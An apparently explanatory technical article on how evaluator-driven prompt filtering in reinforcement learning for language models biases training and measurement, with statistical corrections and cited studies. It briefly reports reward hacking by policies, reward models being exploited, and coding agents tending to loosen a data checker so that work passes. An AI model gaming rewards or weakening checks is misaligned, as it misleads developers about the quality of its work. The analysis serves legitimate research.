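# Circularity when the evaluator also chooses the training distribution

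## How prompts are chosen in reinforcement learning, and where the loop closes

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in training a large language model. In earlier stages, the model learns to imitate existing text. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers to a set of prompts, an *evaluator* scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*. The evaluator may be a short program, but very often it is another language model.

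Developers rarely train on every prompt they have. They drop some, repeat others, and increasingly let models write new ones. These choices often depend on the evaluator's scores or on the policy. An error in the evaluator can then distort the score of an answer and also change which prompts stay in the training data, including by removing prompts that might have exposed the error.

### One training step

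A training step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the policy samples several answers, called *rollouts*, and the evaluator scores them. The number of rollouts per prompt is 32 in *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on an open Chinese model, and 16 in NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

Many developers then use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. If the $G$ answers to a prompt receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, with mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $d$, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

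$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d}$$

In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, and the evaluator gives two of them a 1 and the rest a 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. The update makes the accepted answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable, including any correct answer the evaluator rejected by mistake.

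When the evaluator accepts all eight answers, or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt in that step. Much of prompt selection is meant to avoid wasting computation on such groups, so developers look for prompts on which the policy succeeds some of the time.

### What scores the answers

A *reward model* is a network that learns to predict human preferences. In the common Bradley–Terry form, people compare pairs of answers, and the model learns a score $R$ such that the probability of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $\sigma(R(a) - R(b))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance, uses this form among others. A *judge* is a language model that reads the answer and grades it, sometimes against a reference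 solution or a rubric (a list of criteria). Developers also train language models specifically for grading and call them generative reward models.

A *verifier* checks something more definite, such as whether a final answer matches the key or a program passes its tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word for evaluators with soundness guarantees. In everyday use, it also covers string-matching programs that treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. When there is no answer key, some methods treat the answer that most of the policy's samples agree on as correct. Such an answer is called a *pseudo-label*.

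These evaluators have different weaknesses. According to *GLM-5*, rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models that output a single number are efficient but easier for a policy to exploit than generative ones, which give noisier scores.

All of them make two sorts of mistake. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, write the two rates as

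$$\rho^+ = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad \rho^- = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{right})$$

One study in the review tested two graders on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model judge produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

The averages don't show whether the evaluator's mistakes are random or cluster on certain kinds of prompt, which matters more for prompt selection. A *blind spot* is a kind of prompt on which the evaluator errs systematically while the usual metrics look normal. NVIDIA researchers encountered what looks like one at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* that their system's internal verifier gave its proofs roughly 32 points out of 42. A separate jury of models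 graded the proofs afterwards and gave about the same score, but the official graders gave 30. The whole discrepancy came from two problems on which the verifier and the jury both credited proofs that earned only one point each, so the jury's grading did not reveal the error.

### When the evaluator shapes the prompt distribution

Written as a formula, training tries to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

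Here $x$ is a prompt from the distribution $q$, $y$ is an answer from the policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and $r$ is the evaluator's reward. The developer wants the same average, but with $r$ replaced by the *true reward* $r^*$, the score a correct evaluator would give, and $q$ replaced by the *target distribution* $p$, the mix of prompts on which the model is meant to do well.

Papers usually write the prompt distribution as a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, as if it were fixed in advance. In practice there is a *prompt pool*, in which prompt $x$ has some share $u(x)$, and a *selection rule* that admits it with probability $s(x)$. The policy therefore trains on

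$$q(x) \propto u(x)\, s(x)$$

and $s$ often contains the evaluator. *VeriGraph* (2026), which describes an agent for data analysis, has a typical rule. The policy makes eight attempts at each prompt, and the prompt stays if the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that the evaluator accepts, lies between 0.1 and 0.8. With eight attempts that means between one and six acceptances. For open-ended tasks, a language-model judge's score decides what counts as a pass.

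If the policy answers prompt $x$ correctly with probability $c(x)$, and the error rates on that prompt are $\rho^+(x)$ and $\rho^-(x)$, the expected pass rate is

$$c(x)\,(1 - \rho^-(x)) + (1 - c(x))\,\rho^+(x)$$

A pass rate near zero can mean either that the policy cannot solve the problem or that it regularly solves it and the evaluator rejects the solutions. The selection rule uses only the pass rate, so it treats both cases the same way.

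Suppose a pool contains 1,000 math problems, 100 of which have no solution, and the correct answer to those is to say so. The policy answers 60% of each kind correctly. The judge is perfect except that it mistakes "no solution exists" for a refusal and rejects it. It therefore rejects 10% of the correct answers across the pool, and anyone who sorts the scores by problem type will notice that every problem without a solution scored zero.

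Now the developer removes every problem on which the judge accepted none of eight rollouts. This removes all 100 unsolvable problems and keeps nearly all of the other 900, because the chance of eight wrong answers in a row on one of those is below one in a thousand. A person who rechecks every verdict in the remaining data will find no mistakes. The average reward rises from 54% to 60%, but the policy will get no practice in recognising unsolvable problems.

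If the rule instead kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the pool, those same 100 problems would fill the training set. The effect of the judge's flaw on the data therefore also depends on the selection rule.

### Four forms of the loop

There are four main ways $q$ can depend on the evaluator or the policy, and they differ in how much information enters from outside the loop. How much enters is probably the most useful question to ask about any particular system. Chen and colleagues rank the signals used for self-improvement from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of itself, and observe that demonstrated gains follow that ranking.

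| Form | Who chooses the prompts | Who scores the answers | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score filter | The evaluator, through the scores it gives on an existing pool | The same evaluator, sometimes with others | The pool, and reference answers for some tasks |
| Pass-rate filter | Policy and evaluator together, through the share of rollouts accepted | Usually the same evaluator | The pool, and often answer keys or tests |
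| Self-written problems | The policy, or a proposer that trains alongside it | A verifier, a judge or the policy's majority vote | Sometimes only a program that runs code, or some seed material |
| Evaluator trained inside the loop | The evaluator or the policy, by selecting or producing the examples from which the evaluator learns | The evaluator that results | Human judgments or rubrics, often few |

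Shen and colleagues used a simple score filter. They ran a generative reward model over newly collected prompts, kept the 10% with the lowest scores, and then used the same model as part of the reward in training. A judge can also score the prompt itself. *Act Wisely* (2026), which studies models that handle images and tools, first uses a judge to remove prompts with corrupted images or unclear questions, then applies a pass-rate filter.

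Pass-rate filters are close to routine. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA measured pass rates with the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, dropped every prompt the model always solved, and moved from easier prompts to harder ones as training went on. Once progress stalled, it measured the pass rates again with the best checkpoint so far and built a new curriculum, so the policy's own progress changed which prompts it trained on. NVIDIA carried this procedure over to its larger models, including *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). For a specialist in competitive programming, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* removed every problem that an earlier checkpoint solved in eight of eight attempts, which left about 3,500.

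The evaluator in these programming tasks is a set of tests, but in other work it is a model. Moshkov and colleagues trained on 9,597 proof problems, chosen because the starting model solved them in one to three of four attempts, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, another developer's language model.

*GLM-5* describes a filter that uses more outside information. For mathematics and science, it kept problems that the developers' previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models from OpenAI and Google could solve. A strong model's success is evidence that the problem has an answer the grader will accept, so the filter should remove broken problems. It doesn't help if the grader rejects a certain kind of right answer from every model, because those problems look unsolvable for the strong models too and are dropped.

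Selection can also run continuously, as in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), which trains a research agent. Language-model judges grade the agent's reports against human-written rubrics. The scheduler keeps a running estimate of each question's mean reward and, after every group of answers, averages the old estimate with the latest group's mean reward. It sorts questions into five bins by this estimate and tracks how widely rewards spread in each bin, because GRPO needs differences in reward to learn. The judges' scores therefore change $q$ at every step.

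Model-written problems have also become common, though the model that writes them is often not the policy being trained. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes pipelines in which models turn material such as GitHub code changes into training tasks, including executable tasks for reinforcement learning. For one training stage, the developers used two outside models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write both tasks and solutions. Many of the pipelines check the format and behaviour of an example but do not verify its final answer. Coding agents did much of the data processing. The developers saw that when the format checker rejects most of a dataset, the easiest fix for an agent is to loosen the checker, so they put a notice at the top of the checker's code that forbids changes unless the user types a secret word.

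The loop is tighter when the problem writer and the policy develop together. In *SynCo* (2026), a synthesizer (the *proposer*) writes tasks for a reasoner (the *solver*), and an *admission gate* decides which tasks enter training. When the gate rejects a task, the synthesizer receives a penalty of 0.5 and the reasoner does not train on the task. *FrogNano* (2026) trains a small coding agent in five rounds and generates a new set of tasks for each round, calibrated to the current policy.

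The evaluator can itself be a product of the loop. For tasks without a checkable answer, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the policy network as the judge instead of a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning improves the network's grading and writing jointly, with what the report calls "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". At NVIDIA, the loop spans several models. An earlier reward model picked the best of several candidate replies for Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat training data. The developers built a new, larger generative reward model from the resulting model, because stronger policies had increasingly exploited the weaknesses of smaller reward models. The new reward model scored the chat training of Nemotron 3 Ultra and later, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), that of another model. A quirk of the first evaluator can therefore reach the second through the data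 the first one selected.

It is hard to establish how common each form is at the leading companies. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that reports on several leading models describe synthetic data as central to training agents, but the developers release neither the datasets nor detailed accounts of how they made them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar lack of disclosure about the rubrics that developers use in training and data pipelines. The olympiad project is an exception, because Moshkov and colleagues released the problems that survived their filter, and the pool they started from is also public. Anyone can compare the two to see which problems the judge's verdicts removed.

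## How selection biases what is learned and measured

A filter can raise, lower or leave unchanged the evaluator's error rate in the training data, depending on the covariance between a prompt's chance of selection and the evaluator's error on that prompt.

### The covariance identity

Let $e(x)$ be the chance that the evaluator's verdict on a rollout for prompt $x$ is wrong. In terms of the error rates already defined,

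$$e(x) = c(x)\,\rho^-(x) + (1 - c(x))\,\rho^+(x)$$

Write $\mathbb{E}_u$ for an average over the prompt pool, and $\bar{s} = \mathbb{E}_u[s]$ for the share of the pool that the selection rule admits. The training distribution is $q(x) = u(x)\,s(x)/\bar{s}$, so the average error among selected prompts is $\mathbb{E}_q[e] = \mathbb{E}_u[s\,e]/\bar{s}$. The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, which gives $\mathbb{E}_u[s\,e] = \bar{s}\,\mathbb{E}_u[e] + \mathrm{Cov}_u(s, e)$. Dividing by $\bar{s}$,

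$$\mathbb{E}_q[e] = \mathbb{E}_u[e] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_u(s, e)}{\bar{s}}$$

Survey statisticians use the same relation for nonresponse, with the probability of responding in place of $s$. In *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, Flygare and Hedlin credit it to Bethlehem's 1988 work and note that the covariance is hard to estimate because some people did not respond. A developer who keeps only the filtered prompts has the same difficulty.

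Take a pool of 1,000 prompts. On 900 of them the evaluator errs 2% of the time, and on the other 100 it errs 40% of the time, so the pool average is 0.058. Three selection rules give three different pictures of this evaluator:

| Share kept of the 900 | Share kept of the 100 | Prompts kept | Covariance term | Average error among kept prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 200 | 0 | 0.058 |
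| 20% | 80% | 260 | +0.079 | 0.137 |
| 20% | 0% | 180 | −0.038 | 0.020 |

For the middle row, $\bar{s}$ is 0.26 and the covariance is 0.0205, so their ratio is 0.079. A rule that favours low scores or disagreement can easily behave like this, because prompts that the evaluator handles badly tend to look difficult. The evaluator is then wrong on nearly one verdict in seven, and a modest spot check would reveal the problem. The last row is more troublesome because someone who rechecks the 180 remaining prompts finds one error in fifty verdicts and may conclude that the evaluator is reliable, although it is as bad as before.

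The identity also limits how far selection can shift the average error. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the shift is at most the standard deviation of $e$ times the ratio of the standard deviation of $s$ to its mean. In this pool the standard deviation of $e$ is 0.114. If the standard deviation of the selection chances is only a tenth of their mean, the average error can move by at most about 0.011. Hard filters set many chances to zero, which makes the ratio larger, so the bound no longer guarantees a small shift.

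### From measured error to the training objective

The derivation also holds when $e$ is the gradient that each prompt contributes, rather than an error rate. The covariance term is then the difference between the update that training makes and the update that unselected prompts would have produced. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states that the usual policy-gradient estimate is unbiased for an objective when the prompts come from the distribution in that objective. Training on selected prompts follows the gradient of a different objective.

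*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) derives the training objective when selection depends on the pass rate. Suppose a prompt with pass rate $p_\theta(x)$ receives weight $w(p_\theta(x))$, either through a larger gradient or through more frequent sampling. Training then maximises the average of $f(p_\theta(x))$, where $f$ is the function whose derivative is $w$. Weights of $1/p$ correspond to maximising the average logarithm of the pass rate, which gives hard prompts much more influence. *Reinforce-Ada* does this on purpose, and reports that its adaptive sampling reaches the same performance as GRPO up to twice as fast for the same total number of samples.

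The derivation assumes that the verifier's reward is correct. If the policy answers a kind of prompt correctly 60% of the time, but the evaluator rejects nine in ten of those correct answers, the observed pass rate is 0.06. The rule then gives these prompts a weight of about 16.7, ten times the 1.7 they would get with an accurate evaluator.

Such weights also change as the policy improves. *CurveRL* (2026) treats reweighting as control over an effective prompt distribution that depends on the policy, so $s$, and therefore the covariance, can change from one update to the next. A single measurement of the bias at the start of training is a poor guide to its size later.

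### Weights that undo selection

If developers know each prompt's chance of selection, they can correct an average for the selection by weighting the prompts. An *importance weight* is one divided by that chance, up to a constant. In the middle row of the table, each of the 180 easy prompts gets a weight of 5 and each of the 80 difficult ones a weight of 1.25. The weighted errors sum to $180 \times 5 \times 0.02 + 80 \times 1.25 \times 0.40 = 58$, and dividing by the 1,000 prompts in the pool gives 0.058. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. *PAIR* (2026) applies it to the sampling of rollouts and states that the chances of inclusion must be known and positive.

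The fullest treatment for machine learning comes from *active learning*, in which a model chooses the items that a person or an experiment will label. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, start with a pool of $N$ unlabelled items, of which the learner selects $M$. Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the model's loss on item $i$, a number that grows as its prediction gets worse. The quantity of interest is the *risk* $r$, the expected loss on the population from which the pool came. Researchers usually estimate it by a plain average over the selected items,

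$$\tilde{R} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}_{i_m}$$

The average loss over the selected items is biased, generally upwards, because active learners pick items that are hard to predict. In one survey of fifteen highly cited papers that applied active learning to images using neural networks, two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

Dividing each loss by its chance of selection does not quite work here, since the learner draws items one after another and never draws the same one twice. The first correction, called PURE (plain unbiased risk estimator), deals with this by adding back what the learner has already seen. If $g_m$ is the chance that the rule gave to the item drawn at step $m$, then

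$$\tilde{R}_{\text{PURE}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left( \frac{\mathcal{L}_{i_m}}{N g_m} + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{m-1} \mathcal{L}_{i_t} \right)$$

The first term in the bracket, averaged over the possible draws at step $m$, equals the total loss of the items still in the pool, divided by $N$. The second term adds the losses of the items already drawn, also divided by $N$. Their expected sum is the average loss of the whole original pool, so every bracket is an unbiased estimate of the risk.

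PURE has an awkward property. It gives early draws more weight than late ones even when the selection is uniform. LURE, the "levelled" version, removes this. It multiplies the loss of each selected item by a weight and averages the products. If $k$ items remain in the pool just before draw $m$, the weight of the item drawn is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N - M}{k - 1} \left( \frac{1}{k\, g_m} - 1 \right)$$

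Each LURE weight averages 1, whatever its position in the order of draws. All the weights are exactly 1 if selection is uniform or the learner has labelled the entire pool. Suppose a learner will draw 260 of the 1,000 prompts, and each difficult prompt is four times as likely to be drawn as an easy one. On the first draw, an easy prompt would get a weight of 1.22 and a difficult one 0.50.

Both estimators require every remaining item to have a non-zero chance of being picked at each draw. A rule that would otherwise always pick the top-scoring item can easily meet this requirement by picking a random item some fraction of the time, or by turning its scores into probabilities and drawing items with those probabilities. If the rule never picks certain items, both estimators fall short of the risk, on average, by the total loss on those items divided by $N$.

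In the example, where the evaluator's error is the loss, ignoring the 100 difficult prompts removes $100 \times 0.40 / 1000 = 0.04$ from the estimate. The corrected estimate is 0.018, slightly further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.02. Reweighting the other 900 prompts cannot recover the missing amount, because they contain no information about it.

Pass-rate filters with fixed cutoffs often leave some prompts with no chance of being selected. For example, a prompt is never selected if the evaluator rejects every possible answer to it. A prompt near a cutoff can still get in, because rollouts are random.

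A small chance of selection for each prompt is enough to make the estimate unbiased, but the estimate can then vary widely between runs. If each of the 100 difficult prompts has a 1% chance of being selected, each one selected gets a weight of 100. In about 37% of runs, none is selected and the estimate is still near 0.018. In the other runs, one or a few prompts represent the whole group.

### When the selector also supplies the labels

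An active learner chooses the questions and someone else answers them. The label may be expensive, but it comes from a doctor, a laboratory or an annotator whose judgment does not depend on the selection rule. The losses in PURE and LURE are therefore losses against real answers. In reinforcement learning with a judge that also filters the prompts, the judge supplies the answer too. The gap between the reward that training records and the one the developer wants has two parts:

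$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \mathbb{E}_p[r^*] = \big( \mathbb{E}_q[r] - \mathbb{E}_p[r] \big) + \big( \mathbb{E}_p[r] - \mathbb{E}_p[r^*] \big)$$

Here $r$ is again the evaluator's reward and $r^*$ the true reward, each averaged over rollouts. Importance weights can remove the first bracket, which comes from selection, but do not change the second. The error rate $e(x)$ in the covariance identity also cannot be measured from inside the loop, because the evaluator's verdicts are compared only with themselves.

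For the judge that misclassifies "no solution exists" as a refusal, suppose the developer now lets a tenth of the zero-scoring problems through the filter and gives each a weight of 10. About ten of the 100 unsolvable problems return, and the weighted average reward goes back to 54%, the judge's average for the pool, while the true figure is still 60%. The policy also learns nothing from the returned problems, since all their rollouts still score zero. It would be worse if the judge occasionally accepted an invented number on such a problem, because the policy would then learn to invent numbers, with ten times the usual weight.

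Wrong rewards need a correction of their own. For an evaluator that gives 0 or 1 and has known error rates, the adjusted reward

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) builds a noise correction into GRPO and recovers an exactly unbiased gradient of the noise-free objective for a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

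The result then depends on which error rates go into the formula. Across the pool, the judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, so the adjusted reward is $r/0.9$. This raises the average from 54% to the correct 60%, which makes the problem look solved even though the solvable problems now average 67% and the unsolvable ones still average zero. Using separate rates for the unsolvable problems does not help. The judge rejects every answer to them, so $\rho^-$ is 1, $\rho^+$ is 0, and the denominator is zero. No formula can correct these verdicts, because they are the same for right and wrong answers.

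Some labels have to come from a source other than the judge. At every GRPO step, *ABC-Align* (2026) draws one batch of prompts with trusted labels and another without, then uses the labelled batch to decide how to combine the two. Its analysis assumes that both batches come from a common prompt distribution. If a developer pays for human labels only on prompts that passed the judge's filter, the correction covers those prompts and the developer learns nothing about the ones the judge removed.

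### Evidence that the bias can help

Experiments with neural networks don't support the idea that developers should weight their training data whenever they know each example's chance of being selected.

Farquhar and colleagues first fitted a straight line to curved data, using a pool of 101 points that included a small cluster of five unusual ones. The weights clearly improved the fit. They then trained a neural network with roughly 80,000 parameters on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after giving random labels to 10% of the images and making zeros 100 times as common as nines. The learner started with ten labelled images and added one at a time, favouring those expected to be most informative. After every third addition, they trained separate networks on the same images with the plain average, PURE and LURE. Both weighted versions removed the bias without making the estimate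 of the risk noisier. Yet the networks trained with them had slightly higher test loss and somewhat lower accuracy than the network trained with the biased average. The weighted networks also did about as well or slightly worse in tests with a balanced version of the digits, a different kind of network and a collection of clothing images.

Their explanation is that two errors partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training items better than new ones, so its training loss understates the risk. Active selection favours hard items, which makes the training loss overstate the risk. Removing only the second error leaves nothing to offset the first. A straight line can hardly overfit, so removing the second error does no harm in that case.

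Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation on networks that adapt their depth to the amount of data. They confirmed that these networks overfit less than a standard alternative, so LURE should have helped them if overfitting and selection bias normally cancel. It made almost no difference to test performance on nine regression datasets, with 40 repetitions of each experiment. Murray and colleagues suggest that the extra variance from unequal weights offset the gain from removing bias. They also doubt that overfitting and selection bias can cancel in the way the earlier paper describes, because error from variance always adds to error from bias. Their selection rule was much closer to uniform than the one in the digit experiment, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

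*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (van Tulder and Loog, 2022) gives the variance explanation some independent support. It uses a constructed dataset with two dense clusters and a thin ring of outliers around them, each with the opposite label to its nearest cluster. A linear model selected the examples, and a more flexible classifier trained on them with importance weights. With 500 examples available, the flexible classifier's error was 4.2%, against 2.8% when it trained on random examples. With 10,000 available, the errors were 2.1% and 1.6%. In many runs, a single outlier with a large weight had distorted the classifier. Van Tulder and Loog had to tune the density of the ring to produce the effect, so the result is better evidence that the effect can occur than that it is common. On existing datasets, dropping the weights improved results in quite a few cases and worsened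 them in others.

Their more general objection is that weighting cannot restore missing detail, because one example weighted to count as fifty still provides only one example's information. A second constructed dataset had two large clusters in the middle and two tiny ones, each with 1% of the data, at the edges. The linear model could not classify the tiny clusters correctly, so it selected few examples from them. The flexible classifier could have learned them, but at small sample sizes it did worse with the linear model's selection than with a random one. A prompt set that developers filter for one checkpoint and reuse for another carries the same risk, though van Tulder and Loog did not study language models.

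These results are a good reason not to weight training data by default, but they are weaker evidence that a judge's own filter is harmless. In the digit experiment, the selection rule favored hard images, but every remaining image could still enter the training set. A filter that drops whatever the judge rejects excludes those examples entirely. The random labels in the digit experiment are also a mild kind of error. The selection rule could not see an image's label before choosing it, so the covariance between selection and label error was close to zero. When the judge's verdict determines both the label and the selection, that covariance can be large.

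The case for weights is stronger for measurement than for training. Farquhar and colleagues recommend LURE for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting is no longer a factor, and *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (2021) uses it only to measure how much a network overfits. For the same reason, it is useful to know the selection chances when auditing filtered data.

### When a shifted mix changes the best policy

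The bias described so far affects averages and the weight of each prompt in an update. A sufficiently capable policy might still learn the right answer to every prompt, whatever the proportions, but only if it can tell which kind of situation it is in.

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call the problem *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. Their example is a self-driving car that learns in simulation. Ice is rare and hard to see, so a curriculum that selects challenging conditions will show the car a lot of it. The car learns to expect ice and drives slowly even in fine weather, which is the best behaviour on its training roads but poor behaviour on real ones.

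To say when this happens, let $\theta$ stand for the hidden features of the environment, such as where the ice is, and $\tau$ for everything the agent has observed and done so far. Let $\bar{P}$ be the real distribution of $\theta$ and $P$ the curriculum's. The value of following policy $\pi$ after history $\tau$ satisfies

$$\bar{V}(\pi \mid \tau) \propto \sum_\theta \bar{P}(\theta)\, \tilde{P}(\tau \mid \theta)\, \tilde{V}(\pi \mid \tau, \theta)$$

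where the terms with a tilde do not depend on how common each $\theta$ is. The curriculum replaces $\bar{P}(\theta)$ with $P(\theta)$. If the history already settles what $\theta$ is, only one term of the sum survives and the replacement changes nothing. If the agent remains uncertain, the proportions decide how it should bet, and a different mix can have a different best policy. The authors call features that stay uncertain in this way *aleatoric*, and they include cases where the agent could find out but only at a high cost.

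In one of their tasks, a small shift in the training distribution can be enough to teach an agent the wrong choice. The agent crosses up to eight rooms and must then eat either an apple or a banana, without knowing which is correct. The reward is 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. The apple is correct in 70% of real cases, so always choosing it yields 2.1 on average, while always choosing the banana yields 3.0. The banana remains the better choice until the apple's share passes 10/13, or about 77%. If a curriculum raised that share to 80%, the apple would yield 2.4 and the banana 2.0, so an agent that learned perfectly from its training data would choose the apple even though the banana is better in reality.

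A language model can be in the same position when it fails to solve a math problem. In the earlier pool of 900 solvable and 100 unsolvable problems, if the policy fails to find a solution to a fifth of the solvable problems and all of the unsolvable ones, 36% of its 280 failures are on unsolvable problems. If a guess on a solvable problem succeeds one time in ten, guessing after a failed search is right about 6% of the time, while answering "no solution exists" is right 36% of the time. Once the filter has removed the unsolvable problems, only guessing can earn a reward after a failed search.

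This last case breaks an assumption that Jiang and colleagues make and that LURE also needs. The curriculum and the real distribution must *share support*, meaning that every situation that can occur in reality has some chance of occurring in training. Otherwise, the policy can be poor in the missing situations even when nothing about them is uncertain, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that their method fixes this.

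Where support is shared, the simplest remedy is to stop the curriculum from choosing the hidden features. The curriculum may choose the number of rooms, for instance, but the correct fruit always comes from the real distribution. This is called *naive grounding*, and it works well in the fruit task. On roads, however, the agent then sees ice as rarely as it would in reality, so it gets little practice on it.

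SAMPLR (sample-matched prioritized level replay) lets the curriculum keep choosing icy roads and corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, the agent acts on what it observes on the training road. The algorithm then infers how likely each hidden condition would be, given the same observations, if the road had come from the real distribution. It draws a state from that posterior, simulates the agent's action there, and trains the agent on the resulting reward and next state instead of the ones that occurred. The agent still experiences many icy roads, but the outcomes it learns from for each decision occur in realistic proportions.

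SAMPLR was tested in a racing game with invisible ice. In the real distribution, each stretch of road had about a 6% chance of ice on average. The baselines were random sampling from the real distribution, the underlying curriculum method (PLR), and PLR with naive grounding. After five million training steps, the agents raced on Formula 1 tracks that were longer and more complex than any in training. The table gives mean returns over ten runs, with standard errors.

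| Ice on test tracks | Random sampling | PLR | PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

Jiang and colleagues found no advantage for SAMPLR over naive grounding under realistic conditions. SAMPLR did better on unusually icy tracks, with statistically significant gains at 40% ice and above. PLR, the uncorrected curriculum, did worst in every row, for the opposite reason to the one in the driving example. It showed the agent less ice than random sampling did, which is the reverse of what the purpose of its selection rule would suggest. PLR selects tracks on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable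 return, and these shortfalls were larger on ice-free tracks because higher returns are possible there.

SAMPLR depends on outside knowledge: the real distribution of the hidden features, a simulator that can restart from any state, and correct rewards in that simulator. In the racing experiment, a second copy of the game served as a perfect model of the world. Developers who train on a prompt pool rarely have anything comparable, but they could use naive grounding, which here means fixing the share of unsolvable problems at its target value and selecting by difficulty only within each group. They must already know that unsolvable problems are a group worth tracking, and they must identify them without relying on the judge that rejects the correct answer.

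## Reward models that pick prompts from a pool

Few prompt pools have independent labels for categories such as unsolvable problems, so developers often sort prompts by the evaluator's own scores. Some keep the lowest-scoring prompts, some use the gap between the best and worst answers to a prompt, and some keep only answers on which several judges agree. Each rule removes some of the evaluator's errors and makes others more common in the data that remains.

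### Low scores: the Pre-PPO study

Shen and colleagues developed their score filter after a failed attempt to scale up their training data. They had a million training prompts and collected five million more, mainly in mathematics, coding, instruction following and creative writing. Training on the combined set brought no improvement. Test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

The researchers' generative reward model compares the policy's answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. It outputs a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. The policy's answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, suggesting that they were usually better than the references. But when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse. The policy had learned patterns that raise the score without improving the answer, which is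 known as *reward hacking*. The hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores.

They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, about half a million, and added them to the original million. They named the method Pre-PPO, after proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that then trains the policy. Some domains score higher than others, so they normalised the scores within each domain before selecting. They made the selection with a model of about 25 billion parameters and, to save computation, reused the same selection for a model of about 150 billion.

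The final recipe also starts training on coding and mathematics, where the evaluators are harder to exploit. The table compares this combined method with training on the original million prompts.

| Model | Test set | Original prompts | Combined method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25B | Standard | 37.7 | 38.8 | +1.1 |
| 150B | Standard | 49.7 | 50.8 | +1.1 |
| 25B | Harder | 23.9 | 25.1 | +1.2 |
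| 150B | Harder | 34.0 | 35.4 | +1.4 |

Pre-PPO alone produced 1.1 of the 1.4 points in the last row. Human graders also scored the larger model higher with the combined method, at 67.6 against 64.4. Only one of the five task categories they graded, science and mathematics, showed a statistically significant gain on its own.

### What a low score means

A low score is as ambiguous as a low pass rate, because the evaluator may have rejected a good answer. For an evaluator that simply accepts or rejects, the share of rejected answers that are in fact right is

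$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{reject}) = \frac{c\,\rho^-}{c\,\rho^- + (1 - c)(1 - \rho^+)}$$

Suppose the evaluator rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 80% of the time, 22% of the rejections are mistakes. If the policy improves to 95%, 58% of them are, even though the evaluator has not changed. Selecting for low scores therefore excludes the evaluator's false positives and concentrates its false negatives, increasingly so as the policy improves.

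The reference answers are another source of error. For reasoning tasks, Shen and colleagues collected reference solutions. For everything else, they used a Bradley–Terry reward model to pick the best of several answers sampled from the model before reinforcement learning. A low score on a creative writing prompt therefore means that one reward model ranked the policy's answer below one that another reward model had chosen. If both reward models overrate long answers, a short and better one will score low and the prompt will look difficult. The manual inspection covered high-scoring answers, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happened.

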